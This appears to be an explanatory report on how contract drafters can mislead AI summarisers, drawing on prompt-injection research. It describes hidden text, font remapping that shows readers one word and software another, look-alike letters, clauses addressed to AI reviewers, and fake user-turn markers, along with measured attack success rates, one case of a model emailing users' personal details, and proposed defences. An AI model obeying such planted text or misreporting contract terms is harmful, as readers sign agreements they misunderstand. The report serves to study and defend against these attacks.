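# Contracts Written to Mislead AI Summarisers, and Who Bears the Loss

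## How an AI summary comes between a contract and its reader

A contract summariser is an AI tool that condenses a contract, or answers questions about it, for someone deciding whether to sign. General chatbots do this, as do products built for lawyers. The contract's recipient (the reader) often looks at the summary first and sometimes looks at nothing else. The party that wrote the contract (the drafter) can exploit this by putting text in the file that software picks up but people cannot see, adding visible sentences that address AI systems, or choosing wording that a model tends to misjudge. The summary then misdescribes the deal, the reader signs, and the loss must fall on the drafter, the reader, the company that made the tool (the toolmaker) or a lawyer who relied on it.

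Contract law is based on assent, and people who sign a document ordinarily agree to its terms, whether or not they have read them. Most contracts people encounter are standard forms, which one side writes in advance and the other accepts or refuses as a whole. Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues point out in *Read But Not Understood?* (2026) that the law assumes meaningful assent to such forms, yet most consumers do not read them and those who do often struggle to understand them. Summaries from the drafter do not help much. For *TermSight* (2026), Huang, August and Sundaram interviewed 20 people who had just gone through the terms of a large online service. Three had opened a policy with the company's summary at the top, and all three found that it left out key details. One had to scroll well past the summary to learn that the company could close an account for no reason.

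An independent summary has appeal, though Arbel and Becher warned in *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) that firms could manipulate the tools that produce it. Many small businesses already have access to such tools. In the survey behind Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026), 76% of small businesses reported using AI. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. Neither figure measures how many people use AI to read contracts.

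### From the file to the signature

In a hypothetical case, a small firm receives a supplier's contract that renews for three years and charges a $48,000 fee for leaving. The owner uploads the contract to a summariser, reads in the summary that the firm can leave at any time for free, and signs.

A PDF or word-processor document has a text layer, the stored characters that software extracts, as well as information that governs how each page looks. The two can differ, often for good reasons. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law-firm alert by Bush and Gray, mentions the invisible text that character-recognition software adds to scanned pages and the tags that make documents accessible to people with disabilities. But a drafter can also deliberately add text that a person looking at the page does not see. Extraction copies the characters but usually drops their colour and size, so white words on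 a white background then look like any others.

Next, the toolmaker has to choose how much of the contract to give the model at once. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test at the legal software company Onit, gave the model each contract whole. Huang and colleagues instead cut the terms into chunks and had GPT-4o write one-sentence summaries of at most twelve words. They checked 116 of the summarised passages by hand and found five where missing context had led to a faulty label for whom the passage favoured or how much it mattered to the user. To answer users' questions, their tool searched for the relevant chunks and gave those to the model. The model can then receive a renewal clause on page 3 without the fee schedule on page 19.

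The AI then writes the summary, and twelve words leave little room for an exception. The owner reads the summary but signs the full contract. Only the original wording binds the parties, so if a term is lost along the way, the owner is mistaken about what the firm owes.

### Instructions and contract in one stream

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word that the program handles as a number. To write a summary, the model takes in a sequence of tokens, computes a likely next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

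The model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the toolmaker's standing instructions, the owner's request for a summary, and the contract, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Bush and Gray call this "a single, undifferentiated token stream" with no enforced boundary between trusted instructions and the material for analysis. "Undifferentiated" is slightly too strong, because developers put special markers between the parts and train their models to give some parts priority over others. But the training only makes a model more likely to follow the markers. A sentence in the contract worded as a command is still processed together with the owner's request, and it can change the summary.

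Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model processes to make the model depart from its user's task. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the tool. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in a document, an email or a web page that somebody else's model later processes. A contract can carry an indirect injection into a system that the drafter has never used and perhaps could not identify.

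### Four versions of the same false summary

The owner's summary can go wrong in at least four ways. Each produces the same sentence about free cancellation, but the case for blaming the drafter depends on the cause.

- Version A: the file is clean and the wording is plain. The summariser simply erred.
- Version B: the drafter put hidden text in the file, either a command to report free cancellation or a counterfeit clause that grants it. The owner could study every page and never see it.
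- Version C: the contract has a machine-addressed clause, a visible sentence telling AI systems how to read, report or skip part of the document. It might direct automated reviewers to describe the customer's exit rights as unrestricted. An owner who read the contract would find it, and would probably wonder why it was there.
- Version D: all the wording is visible and none of it is an instruction. A clause with the heading "Freedom to leave" might let the customer go at any time "subject to Schedule 3", where the $48,000 appears as an "adjustment".

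Versions B and C are prompt injection. In version D, the model still summarises the contract, but does it badly. That makes version D closer to ordinary sly drafting, which can also mislead a human.

Telling version A from version B or C requires an experiment, in which an investigator deletes the suspect text, runs the same summariser again and checks whether the exit fee reappears in the summary. A model can give different answers to the same input, so the investigator needs many runs with the text and many without it. Version D is harder to test because it has no added sentence to delete. The investigator has to rewrite the clause plainly and compare summaries of the two wordings. Even a clear difference would not show whether the drafter had AI in mind, because many contracts are badly written by accident.

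### How accurate summaries are when nobody interferes

If summarisers often omit exit fees on their own, as in version A, a reader will find it harder in the other three versions to show that the drafter caused the omission.

Arbel and Becher (2023) ran an early test in *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, giving consumer contracts from companies such as Netflix and Google to several models, including early versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Their prompt asked the models to make the text shorter and simpler without losing information or necessary legal concepts. They measured length and readability by formula and judged quality themselves.

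Versions of the abstract differ on how much the models shortened contracts. The version in *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, a blog post by the consumer group Public Citizen, gives 49%. Another gives 66.9%, with a saving of 14 minutes 41 seconds in reading time. The publisher's summary of the finished chapter, *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (2025), gives no percentage. The larger figure fits the detailed results better. According to a machine-generated digest on one author's website, Arbel (2024), *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, the models cut contracts to about 30% of their original length, and reading time in one comparison fell from 20 minutes 45 seconds to 6 minutes 6 seconds.

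The models lowered the contracts' reading level by an average of only 1.47 school grades, and some made the contracts harder to read. Both abstracts describe college-level contracts turning into text that a fifth-grader could read, but that result comes from the best model, Claude-001, which lowered the reading level by 5.6 grades, to 5.4.

GPT-4's simplifications also changed the meaning in places. Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". GPT-4 dropped this qualification, so a customer with a legal right to a refund would not learn of it. Its version of the *Wall Street Journal*'s arbitration clause omitted the customer's right to complain to state or federal agencies. Its version of Amazon's terms made clear that goods belong to the buyer once the carrier has them, but not that the buyer then bears the risk of a failed delivery.

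The errors in the Netflix and *Wall Street Journal* versions make the contract look harsher than it is, while those in the Amazon version make it look more lenient. A drafter who wanted to induce errors would want only ones that make the contract look better, so a summary whose errors all do this gives some ground for suspicion, though not much on its own. Arbel offers these clauses as examples, not as a measure of how often such errors occur. The study concluded that smart readers cannot replace a lawyer but could serve well in the many everyday transactions where nobody would hire one.

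Lawyers are also an imperfect standard for comparison. In February 2025 Vals AI, which benchmarks AI tools, gave Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel the top score for summarising documents, 77.2%. Across the four tasks it entered, CoCounsel beat the lawyers' baseline by more than ten points.

Newer studies mostly test whether models can find particular clauses, a narrower task than summarising but easier to mark. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on 510 commercial contracts in which experts had already labelled 41 types of clause. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and reported 11.8% of those that were absent. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% of the present clauses but reported 19.1% of the absent ones. Even when a model found the right clause, it got the content wrong about half the time by the study's marking. This error rate was 65 to 74% for numbers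 and obligations, the categories that would cover an exit fee, and 29 to 35% for dates and periods.

The error rate of one half is too high to apply to summaries. Another model graded the answers under a strict rubric in which one missing exception made the whole answer wrong, and most of the faults it found concerned a clause's exact scope. The rates for missed clauses are a better guide to whether a summary would omit an exit fee entirely, although they also come from models that their makers have since replaced.

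Lincoln and colleagues tested models on the terms that matter to the small firm. They used only 24 contracts, and their employer sells a competing model. They scored each answer with F1, which is 1 for a perfect answer and falls when a model misses something or reports something wrong.

| Term in the contract | F1 for the five general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Right to end the contract without giving a reason | 0.894 to 0.958 |
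| Notice needed to stop a renewal | 1.000 for four models, 0.750 for one |
| Length of the renewal | 0.571 to 0.667 |

The models were good at telling whether a customer could leave but much worse at telling how long a renewal would last. Lincoln and colleagues suspect this is because some contracts spread their renewal terms over several sentences. The scoring may also be partly responsible, since it compared wording and did not allow for different ways of writing the same period. People put up with such errors because the general-purpose models are cheap, at between 15 and 46 cents a contract.

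Some mistakes may come from what a model has learned about contracts in general. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers masked a provision and had models reconstruct it. On one measure, the models scored 53% from a description of the dispute alone and 61% when they also saw the rest of the contract, so they relied mostly on general expectations. Those expectations failed on an artist's contract that departed from the usual brokerage deal, where accuracy without the text fell to barely above chance. The study did not test summaries, but it suggests one way version A could happen. If most contracts of a type allow free cancellation, a model may fill in free cancellation.

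A reader could still catch the error by checking the summary against the text. Huang and colleagues built TermSight to encourage this by linking every summary sentence to the passage behind it. They had 20 people read the terms of two real services for ten minutes each, one with TermSight and one in a plain viewer. Nineteen preferred TermSight, and the group rated their own understanding higher with it, but on average they got 2.00 out of six questions right with TermSight and 2.15 without it. The study had too few people and too little reading time to rule out a small benefit, but a tool that raises confidence without improving comprehension is worrying to rely on when signing a contract. Many readers will have less than ten minutes. *Living Contracts* (Huang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), which drew on research with 18 people, reports that pressure to sign quickly was one of their barriers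 to dealing with contracts.

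## Files that show people one text and give software another

Checking a summary against the contract works only if the reader and the summariser have the same text. If a tool like TermSight displays the source passage as extracted text, and that text differs from the page, the reader will find that the summary matches the passage even though both are wrong.

The text people see in a PDF can differ from the text software extracts because the file consists largely of drawing commands. To put words on a page, the file gives a position, a font and a series of numeric codes. The font holds an outline (a glyph) for each code, and viewing software can draw the outlines without identifying the letters. To support searching, copying and screen readers, a file can also include a separate table that gives the character for each code. In *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice*, van der Slikke-Kirillov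 explains that viewing software uses the glyphs and extraction software uses the table. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the PDF standard does not require the glyphs and the table to agree. If the table is missing, extraction programs have to infer the characters from other details of the font, and different programs infer different characters.

A Word file stores each character as a number from Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol its own number. A font supplies the shape for each number. Normal fonts use the expected shapes, but a Word file can carry its own fonts. *Noroboto* (2026), by the legal software company Tritium, explains that this is useful because fonts affect where pages break, and page numbers can have legal meaning. A drafter who supplies the font controls both the stored characters and the shapes on the reader's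 screen.

Liu and Ming require extracted text to be sound, meaning it contains no material claim that the visible page lacks or contradicts, and complete, meaning it omits nothing that would change the result of the task. In the small firm's supplier contract, an invisible clause granting free exit would make the text unsound, and a fee clause that software could not decode would make it incomplete. Storing a smaller fee under the visible one would make the text both unsound and incomplete.

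### Extra text that only software reads

Besides using white letters on a white page, a drafter can hide extra text by making it transparent or too small to see, covering it with an image, or placing it beyond the edge of the page. In *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) described several of these methods and listed contract analysis among the AI uses at risk. Hidden instructions have already appeared in court filings in Connecticut and Brazil.

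A contract drafter could also hide a false clause instead of an instruction. This may work better, because nothing in the clause's wording marks it as out of place. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a pair of algebra quizzes that looked identical. One quiz had hidden text that included commands addressed to AI systems and an ordinary sixth problem. Neither assistant visibly obeyed the commands, but both solved the sixth problem.

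Howard ran each assistant only once on each quiz, so the test doesn't show how often this happens. Both assistants noted that the problem did not appear on the printed page. A similar note in a contract summary would alert an attentive reader, if the summariser's format had room for one.

### Visible terms that software cannot read

Tritium published *Noroboto* in May 2026 after working with a team from LegalQuants. In its basic form, the method replaces every character in a contract with a code that has no standard meaning, and an embedded font draws the proper letter for each code. A person sees a normal contract, while software extracts gibberish.

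The best models could still read the text. ChatGPT 5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, treated the first version as a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter always has the same stand-in, and broke it. It also found the original letter names, which the team had left in the font by mistake. The team fixed both weaknesses, but the extracted text was gibberish, an obvious sign that extraction had failed. Leading models that could use tools and reason at length turned the pages into images instead and recovered the text with optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters by their shapes.

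Free services did worse. Some models made up the contents of the scrambled document instead of summarising it, and one suggested that the party disclosing information was "Google, Inc." A reader could probably spot that kind of invention, but it is harder to notice an omission, which a drafter can cause by scrambling only the unwelcome words.

To test this, the team used a non-disclosure agreement whose duties extended to each party's "successors and assigns", and scrambled the part that extended them. It then asked the platforms whether anything in the document extended the duties in this way. Some platforms, particularly cheap ones, answered wrongly when given the Word version. The rest of the contract was legible, so there was much less to indicate a problem.

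Look-alike letters can also hide a visible term from software. Several Latin and Cyrillic letters look the same but have different Unicode numbers. *The Contract That Could Get You Fired*, an article signed vdSK, describes a folder of ten contracts that vdSK had an AI coding tool build. Four of the contracts were under Delaware law, and in one of those four, Cyrillic letters replaced some of the Latin letters in "Delaware". A search for the word returned the other three and gave no warning that it had missed one.

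vdSK expects a chatbot that receives the contract itself to cope with the odd letters. The risk is greater for a tool that searches first and gives the model only what the search returns. If the search matches exact characters, a few substitutions could keep a fee schedule from ever reaching the model. The weakness is not peculiar to contract tools. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, used changes in encoding that people cannot see to disrupt machine translation and toxic-content filters, and to manipulate the results of commercial search engines.

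### A visible word with a different word behind it

Tritium found that the most effective version of *Noroboto* kept all the text legible. A test agreement displayed Maryland as its governing law, but the stored characters spelled "Delaware". Every platform Tritium tested reported Delaware law when given the Word file, and most also did when given the PDF.

The team hypothesises that these systems use extracted text whenever it looks valid, because turning pages into images and running OCR takes more computing power. Scrambled text pushes them towards OCR, but "Delaware" does not because it is a plausible choice of law for an American contract. The team also suspects that systems are less likely to run OCR on long documents.

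The difference between Word and PDF may simply be due to scans. Many PDFs are scans with no usable text, so toolmakers have long needed a way to read PDF pages as images. They need this less for Word files because software can normally read the text directly.

Tritium sells legal software. *Noroboto* is a demonstration rather than a measured trial, and it does not report the number of runs, so it cannot show how often the replacement would succeed in practice. It does show that one altered word can defeat systems that recovered a whole scrambled contract.

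Amounts of money are an obvious target. A week after *Noroboto* appeared, van der Slikke-Kirillov described a PDF that shows readers a settlement amount of $1,400,000 but gives software $400. The file displays the amount in a standard font, and the false entries are in the separate table that extraction software uses. The same method could show the small firm's owner a fee of $48,000 while giving the summariser $480.

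An accessibility feature can have a similar effect. A PDF can include replacement text for a visible passage, mainly for screen readers and copying. In an example from Wermelinger, the page shows a line about a job applicant's track record, but software extracts a request to give the applicant an ideal score. Neither method puts invisible text on the page, so a filter that looks for white or tiny letters would find nothing.

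### Which systems receive the wrong text

Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026), published in February, three months before *Noroboto*, tested the font method on six platforms. They changed the links between stored codes and glyphs in PDFs that still looked the same as honest ones. Most of the systems that used text extraction got the wrong words, while those that used OCR remained reliable. OCR works from the picture of the page, which the manipulation leaves unchanged.

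The models in these tests were multimodal, able to process images as well as text, but this did not protect the systems that relied on extracted text. If a product sends its model only the stored characters, the model cannot compare them with the page a person sees.

Liu and Ming ran a broader test of 25 ways to make extracted text differ from the page, using 16 sets of PDF-processing software and seven commercial AI services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of the 25, and the worst to 21. They planted harmless false statements rather than commands, which makes their test closer to a counterfeit clause than most work on prompt injection.

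Some of the 25 methods need no false characters. A person reads a two-column fee schedule across each row, but the file may store the whole left column before the right one. Software that follows the stored order extracts a list of labels followed by a list of amounts, with nothing to show which amount belongs to which label. Many PDFs have this fault by accident because of the program that made them.

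The results depended mainly on the software that prepared the document. The same model could receive different text through a web chat, a cloud provider or a developer API. One web service seemed to read short PDFs as images but extract the text from longer ones, so testing it on a two-page sample may not show how it would handle a forty-page contract.

### Where the font method came from

Tritium's team discovered during its project that researchers had described the method a year earlier. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered fonts so that a page displayed harmless text while the file stored an instruction. Yao Liu worked on both that paper and *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017), which was published years before ChatGPT's release. For the earlier paper, the researchers made PDFs whose extracted text differed from the text on the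 page. They used these to manipulate a system that assigned reviewers to academic papers, get past the plagiarism checker Turnitin, and plant misleading entries in three search engines.

Xiong and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and PDFs, then asked a model to read each one. They counted an attempt as successful if the hidden content reached the user. Some instructions promoted a corporate slogan and others a political viewpoint.

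| Type of instruction | Success in PDFs | Success in web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate slogan | 70% | 47% |
| Political viewpoint | 63% | 20% |

A single insertion succeeded 10% of the time, and more frequent insertion raised the rate to as much as 50%. Slogans succeeded 40% of the time at the top of a document and 20% at the bottom. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable of the six models, with success rates of 77% for slogans and 80% for political viewpoints. None of 60 antivirus programs flagged the fonts. In a separate experiment, hidden instructions got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to email users' personal details to an attacker, although it refused direct requests for credit card and Social Security numbers.

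Nearly all the percentages for slogans and political viewpoints are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each probably comes from only a few dozen trials. Toolmakers have since replaced the models, but researchers still use the method. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) applies it to AI systems that review scientific papers, with an instruction stored behind what looks like a copyright notice.

These rates measure whether a model follows an instruction in a document, so they do not apply to altered contract terms. Training a model to ignore such instructions does not train it to ignore a governing-law clause. The model can do what the reader asked and still report that Delaware law governs, when the version people see names a different law.

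### How Tritium checks a font

Tritium's proposed defence keeps the embedded font, so that the layout stays right, but tests it first. The software draws a fixed string of 80 letters and digits in that font and runs OCR on the resulting image. It then counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn one string into the other, a measure known as Levenshtein distance. The score is

accuracy = 1 − (number of changes ÷ number of characters expected).

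A font that displays every character correctly should score exactly 1, and Tritium treats anything lower as a sign of possible deception. In Tritium's test, Google's Noto font scored 1, and a version with M and D swapped scored lower. If the swap affects only the capitals, each of which appears once in the string, and OCR reads everything else correctly, the score is 1 − 2/80, or 0.975.

*Content masking attacks against information-based services*, a patent filing by Liu, Lu and colleagues, who also wrote *PDF Mirage*, describes a method similar to Tritium's. It draws a character from the document in the embedded font, then compares the OCR result with the stored code. It tests characters that the document uses, whereas Tritium's method tests a standard set.

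Tritium acknowledges that its check cannot guarantee detection. The published version covers only unaccented letters and digits, which leaves out punctuation and currency signs. The strict threshold may also flag a legitimate decorative font that OCR misreads. Because the check examines only the font, it would presumably pass the $1,400,000 settlement, where the font is standard and the false entries are elsewhere in the file. It would also pass Cyrillic look-alikes if the font draws them correctly.

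### What evidence survives printing

Suppose the small firm discovers the exit fee a year after signing and has only a printout. The printout shows the $48,000 figure as it appears on the page, but not the characters stored in the file, so nothing on it indicates that a summariser received a different figure.

Scanning the printout does not recover the evidence. Wermelinger, discussing how to remove secrets from PDFs, compares turning pages into images with printing, censoring and scanning them. This feels safe because the old stored text is not carried over. OCR can add a new text layer to the scan, but only from what is visible on the page. If the owner runs the summariser on the scan, the new summary will probably include the fee, and the original summary will look like a random error. This makes a deliberate deception (version B) very hard to distinguish from an honest contract that the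 tool got wrong (version A).

The toolmaker may have kept the text it extracted. Comparing that text with the printout would show that the model received different words from those on the page, but probably not how the difference arose. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) note in *CrackedPDFs* that reducing a PDF to plain text can discard the positions, fonts and display settings that reveal hidden writing. An extracted sentence granting free exit looks the same whether it was written in white, placed off the page or produced by a faulty extraction program.

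A mismatch can also be innocent. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared an AI transcription with text exported from the same PDF. In about 70,000 words, it found roughly 175 cases where the text layer had the wrong character for a glyph, and about 478 where the text layer kept a hyphen from a line break. These faults followed regular patterns. An investigator would be more suspicious of a file that altered the digits of one fee in the drafter's favour but stored the same digits correctly everywhere else.

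Only the original file allows that comparison. The reader should keep it exactly as it arrived, along with the email that delivered it, which helps show that the drafter sent that version. Opening the file and saving it in another format may destroy the evidence. If a Word file loses its embedded font, the program will use another, and the stored word may appear on the page. A reader whose printout shows "Maryland" would then have a file that displays the other state.

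Even with the original file, an investigator who wants to repeat the summary needs the same product as well as the same model. Liu and Ming found that the text a model receives can depend on how the file reaches it. The toolmaker may also have changed its extraction software since the summary was made. A saved copy of the summary, with its date and the name of the product, at least shows what the reader saw before signing.

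## Visible wording that steers a summary

A drafter can also steer a summary with visible wording. This wording appears on a printout, so the small firm's owner could easily prove what the contract said. Causation and intent would be harder to prove.

The methods range from open commands to wording that looks like ordinary drafting. Researchers have tested most of them only on documents other than contracts, such as research papers and court cases, and have usually asked the model for a score or a verdict instead of a summary.

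### Clauses that address the machine

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) includes sample contract clauses that instruct AI reviewers to record something false, to record nothing, or to cite a single section as their only source. The drafter of the supplier's contract could require every AI summary of the customer's exit rights to rely solely on the clause headed "Freedom to leave". That instruction states nothing false, but a summariser that followed it would leave out the $48,000 in Schedule 3.

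A careful reader would notice that such a clause does not affect what the supplier and the firm owe each other. It addresses the owner's software, which is not a party to the contract. Addressing a machine does not prove bad intent, though. Heimann and colleagues also wrote a harmless clause asking AI systems to include the contract's effective date in every summary, which would help the reader.

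Blunt commands have little effect on leading models, at least when the models are grading. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials with student essays and professional research papers, some of which contained an instruction to award full marks. The instructions raised scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro was the most susceptible of the three, and a paragraph-long command near the beginning or in the middle of the longer papers raised its scores by more than ten points. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, the average increase was nearly 20 points. A reader with a free or cheap summariser may be relying on a model closer to that one.

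The leading models mentioned the instruction in only 1.4% of trials. If the owner's summariser ignored a clause addressed to machines, the owner would get an accurate summary but probably wouldn't be warned that the supplier had tried to corrupt it.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) also found a small effect. A command to write a positive review without negatives, placed in 1,441 research papers, raised the average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21. None of these figures can be converted into the chance that a summary will leave out the exit fee, because a rating can change by a fraction of a point, while a summary either mentions the fee or doesn't.

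### Commands and stated preferences

How a request is phrased may matter more than how forceful it is. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) hid text for AI reviewers in 26 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. They phrased one request as though it came from the person using the model: "I prefer this paper to be accepted", followed by a request for the highest possible scores. They submitted every paper ten times with each of four reviewing prompts collected from working researchers. With this request, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 7.93 to 9.79 out of ten. A different text, which told the model that it was a reviewer who wanted to accept the paper, raised it to 9.01.

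Collu and colleagues then tried five commands that other researchers had found hidden in real preprints. The commands had no measurable effect on GPT-4o in the two papers tested. Collu's team suggests that the commands failed partly because they conflicted with the user's request for a review, while a preference only adds to it.

Other models responded differently to the preference. On the same two papers, the average rating from OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, rose from 6.40 to 9.39, while the average from Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7.23 to 7.78.

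The comparison between commands and preferences is flawed because Collu and colleagues began their preferences with a marker that chat systems use to open the user's turn, while the commands from the preprints had no marker. The marker may have led the model to treat the preference as the user's own words, regardless of its grammar. The researchers did not test the request for high scores without the marker. They did remove it from another preference, which asked the model to use Cyrillic letters in its reply, and success fell from 90% to zero on one paper and from 95% to 5% on the other. The marker therefore seems to explain much of the preferences' success. It would look bizarre at the start of a clause in the supplier's contract to anyone who read the page.

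These tests used hidden text, so they provide evidence about the effect of wording but not of visibility. Making the text visible may change little for the model, but it makes a large difference to the owner, who could then read the clause and ask about it.

An obvious defence is to tell the model not to follow instructions in the document. Robert Nogacki, a Polish attorney, describes a test of this in *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing*, an article on the website of his law firm, Kancelaria Skarbiec. In February 2026, Collu and colleagues added a sentence to their reviewing prompts asking GPT-5.2 not to follow any instruction in the PDF. The preference hidden in the PDF still raised the average rating from 7.30 to 9.82, at least as much as it did without the warning.

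Nogacki explains the failure by saying that a preference is not an instruction, so a ban on instructions does not cover it. Another possible explanation is that the marker led the model to take the preference for the user's words, in which case the warning about the PDF would not apply to it.

*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested a similar warning on three models, using 200 samples. The warning changed the results by five percentage points at most, and it affected reviews of clean papers. The paper points out that the warning and the attack reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker can write text that overrides the warning.

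Telling the model to write a negative review worked better. Nogacki reports that the attacks failed when the reviewer did this. By analogy, the owner might be safer asking a summariser for every reason not to sign than asking for a neutral summary with a warning attached, though the answer would probably exaggerate the contract's faults.

### Claims that someone has already checked

A drafter can state that the matter is settled instead of giving the summariser an instruction. In the supplier's contract, the drafter might write that counsel for both sides had reviewed the exit terms and confirmed that no charge applied, or that all exit charges were in a separate side letter, outside any review of the contract. Heimann and colleagues class both as claims about the scope of the review. The summariser may repeat either claim without checking Schedule 3.

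The owner can judge such a claim better than a summariser that has only the contract. An owner who never hired a lawyer knows that no lawyer for the firm approved anything, and one who never received a side letter can ask for it.

Models seem to respond more to assertions than to requests. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that evaluate the work of other AI systems. A note asserting that a category was present swayed the judges far more than a note asking them to check for it, and the effect was largest when the note cited a domain expert.

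Two of the paper's other findings suggest a weaker effect in contracts. A drafter wants the contract to pass, but on four of the five datasets, notes asserting success overturned fewer correct verdicts than notes asserting failure. A drafter can also write only in the material, and notes in the middle of it had about half as much effect as notes in the model's standing instructions or in a final message from the user.

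*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) suggests that a more targeted warning might work. AI judges had to decide whether documents were up to date, and they relied on a record supplied with the documents even when it had a gap. When the researchers told the judges that the record was incomplete, or presented it as less authoritative, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the errors they had missed because of the gap, and Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed. Gemma, a smaller model, caught at most five of 24 errors however the researchers presented the record.

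For Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, both correct catches and false alarms returned. The judges seem to have stopped using the record and gone back to the documents, which is roughly what the owner would want from a summariser faced with a claim of prior approval. A prompt could say that statements about earlier reviews are unverified. This addresses whether a claim is true, whereas telling a model to ignore instructions does not. The test had only 24 pairs of documents per condition and did not involve contracts.

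In *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, a paper for a 2026 workshop on AI and law, Devadiga and Lakshman measured how models respond to pressure when answering legal questions. They asked 180 questions, some about contract clauses, and then challenged the answers without giving a legal reason. The models abandoned 62.1% of their correct answers. On questions with four choices, they adopted the wrong answer that the challenger suggested 49.6% of the time.

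The model that best resisted claims of an attorney's authority still changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed, without claiming any credentials. But the pressure in this study came from the user during a conversation, and developers train models to give a user's words priority over a document's. Nogacki suggests that models may also defer to whoever wrote the document, but he presents this as an inference. A drafter also cannot keep arguing after the model has answered, so the 62.1% figure is a poor guide to the effect of one sentence in a contract.

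### Plain false statements

The drafter could write on page 2 that the customer may leave at any time without charge, and put the exit fee in Schedule 3. This would mislead a person who stopped at page 2 as well as the software, though anyone who read both would find the contradiction. The false statement is also risky for the supplier, because the customer could argue that free exit is a term of the contract.

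To report the problem, a summariser has to find both passages and recognise that they conflict. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues at Arizona State University tested something similar. They used AI models to plant flaws of five types in more than 7,500 contracts from two existing collections: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistency. Each type had one version that conflicted with another part of the contract and one that conflicted with outside law. Three specialists in language processing checked a quarter of the flaws and accepted 98.58% of those as real contradictions.

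In the simplest task, the researchers gave four models altered and original contracts and asked whether each contained any discrepancy. When the flaw was an inconsistency between clauses, accuracy on one of the collections ranged from 34.5% to 53.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 90.1% of the altered contracts, but only 48.2% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 95% of the originals. An owner who asked it whether anything in the supplier's contract was inconsistent would almost always have got a yes, whether or not the contract had been altered.

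The low scores may partly reflect the test. Real contracts often contain contradictions that nobody planted, so some of the false alarms were probably justified. All four models are also old now. A model might well do better if asked about a particular exit fee than about discrepancies anywhere in a long contract. The study measures how well models notice flaws that were not designed to fool AI, so it does not show how easily a drafter could mislead them.

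### Flattering descriptions

Contracts often describe their own terms favourably. The supplier might introduce Schedule 3 as a balanced adjustment between sophisticated parties, consistent with generally accepted practice. An experienced lawyer would probably skip those words and look for the amount. The owner may skip them too, or find them mildly reassuring.

In *AFL-Law*, Malhotra and Dawar tested whether such language changes models' legal verdicts, using 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India. They first obtained a model's verdict on a neutral presentation of each case. They then added an expert's opinion that had no legal relevance, or reworded the presentation to favour one side, and counted how often the verdict changed. They did this with GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort and with three other models, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish.

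In Nogacki's main results, the irrelevant expert changed 37% of Grok 4-3's verdicts and 33% of Llama 4's. Favourable wording changed 100% of verdicts in the most extreme case. GPT-5.4's sensitivity to wording rose from 71% to 76% at the higher reasoning effort, but such a small increase in a sample of 100 cases is little evidence that extra reasoning generally increases sensitivity.

Supreme Court cases are often close and a verdict has to favour one side, whereas an exit fee is stated in the contract. Flattering words therefore seem more likely to affect a summariser's answer when the owner asks whether the exit terms are fair than when the owner asks how much it costs to leave. They could still affect a summary by leading the model to treat the fee as routine and leave it out to save space.

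The summary would probably not reveal what had influenced it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added superficial cues, such as an answer's supposed source, to pairs of answers that AI judges compared. The judges often changed their verdicts without acknowledging the cue. If an owner asked the summariser why it called the exit terms standard, it might give a plausible explanation that didn't mention the supplier's description of them.

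### Irrelevant citations

A citation can make a clause look well founded even when the source is irrelevant. Nogacki gives the example of a clause that limits liability and cites section 205 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, as support. That section covers good faith in performing and enforcing a contract, not liability caps. A lawyer would know this or could quickly look it up, but the small firm's owner would probably see only that the clause cited some law.

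The main evidence comes from an experiment on ordinary answers to questions. Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, added a fake but properly formatted reference to the weaker of two answers. They then counted how often a judge switched to that answer. Nogacki reports these rates:

| Judge | Preference switched to the answer with the fake reference |
|---|---|
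| Claude 3 Opus | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 66% |
| Human judges | 37% |
| Random choice | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 32% |

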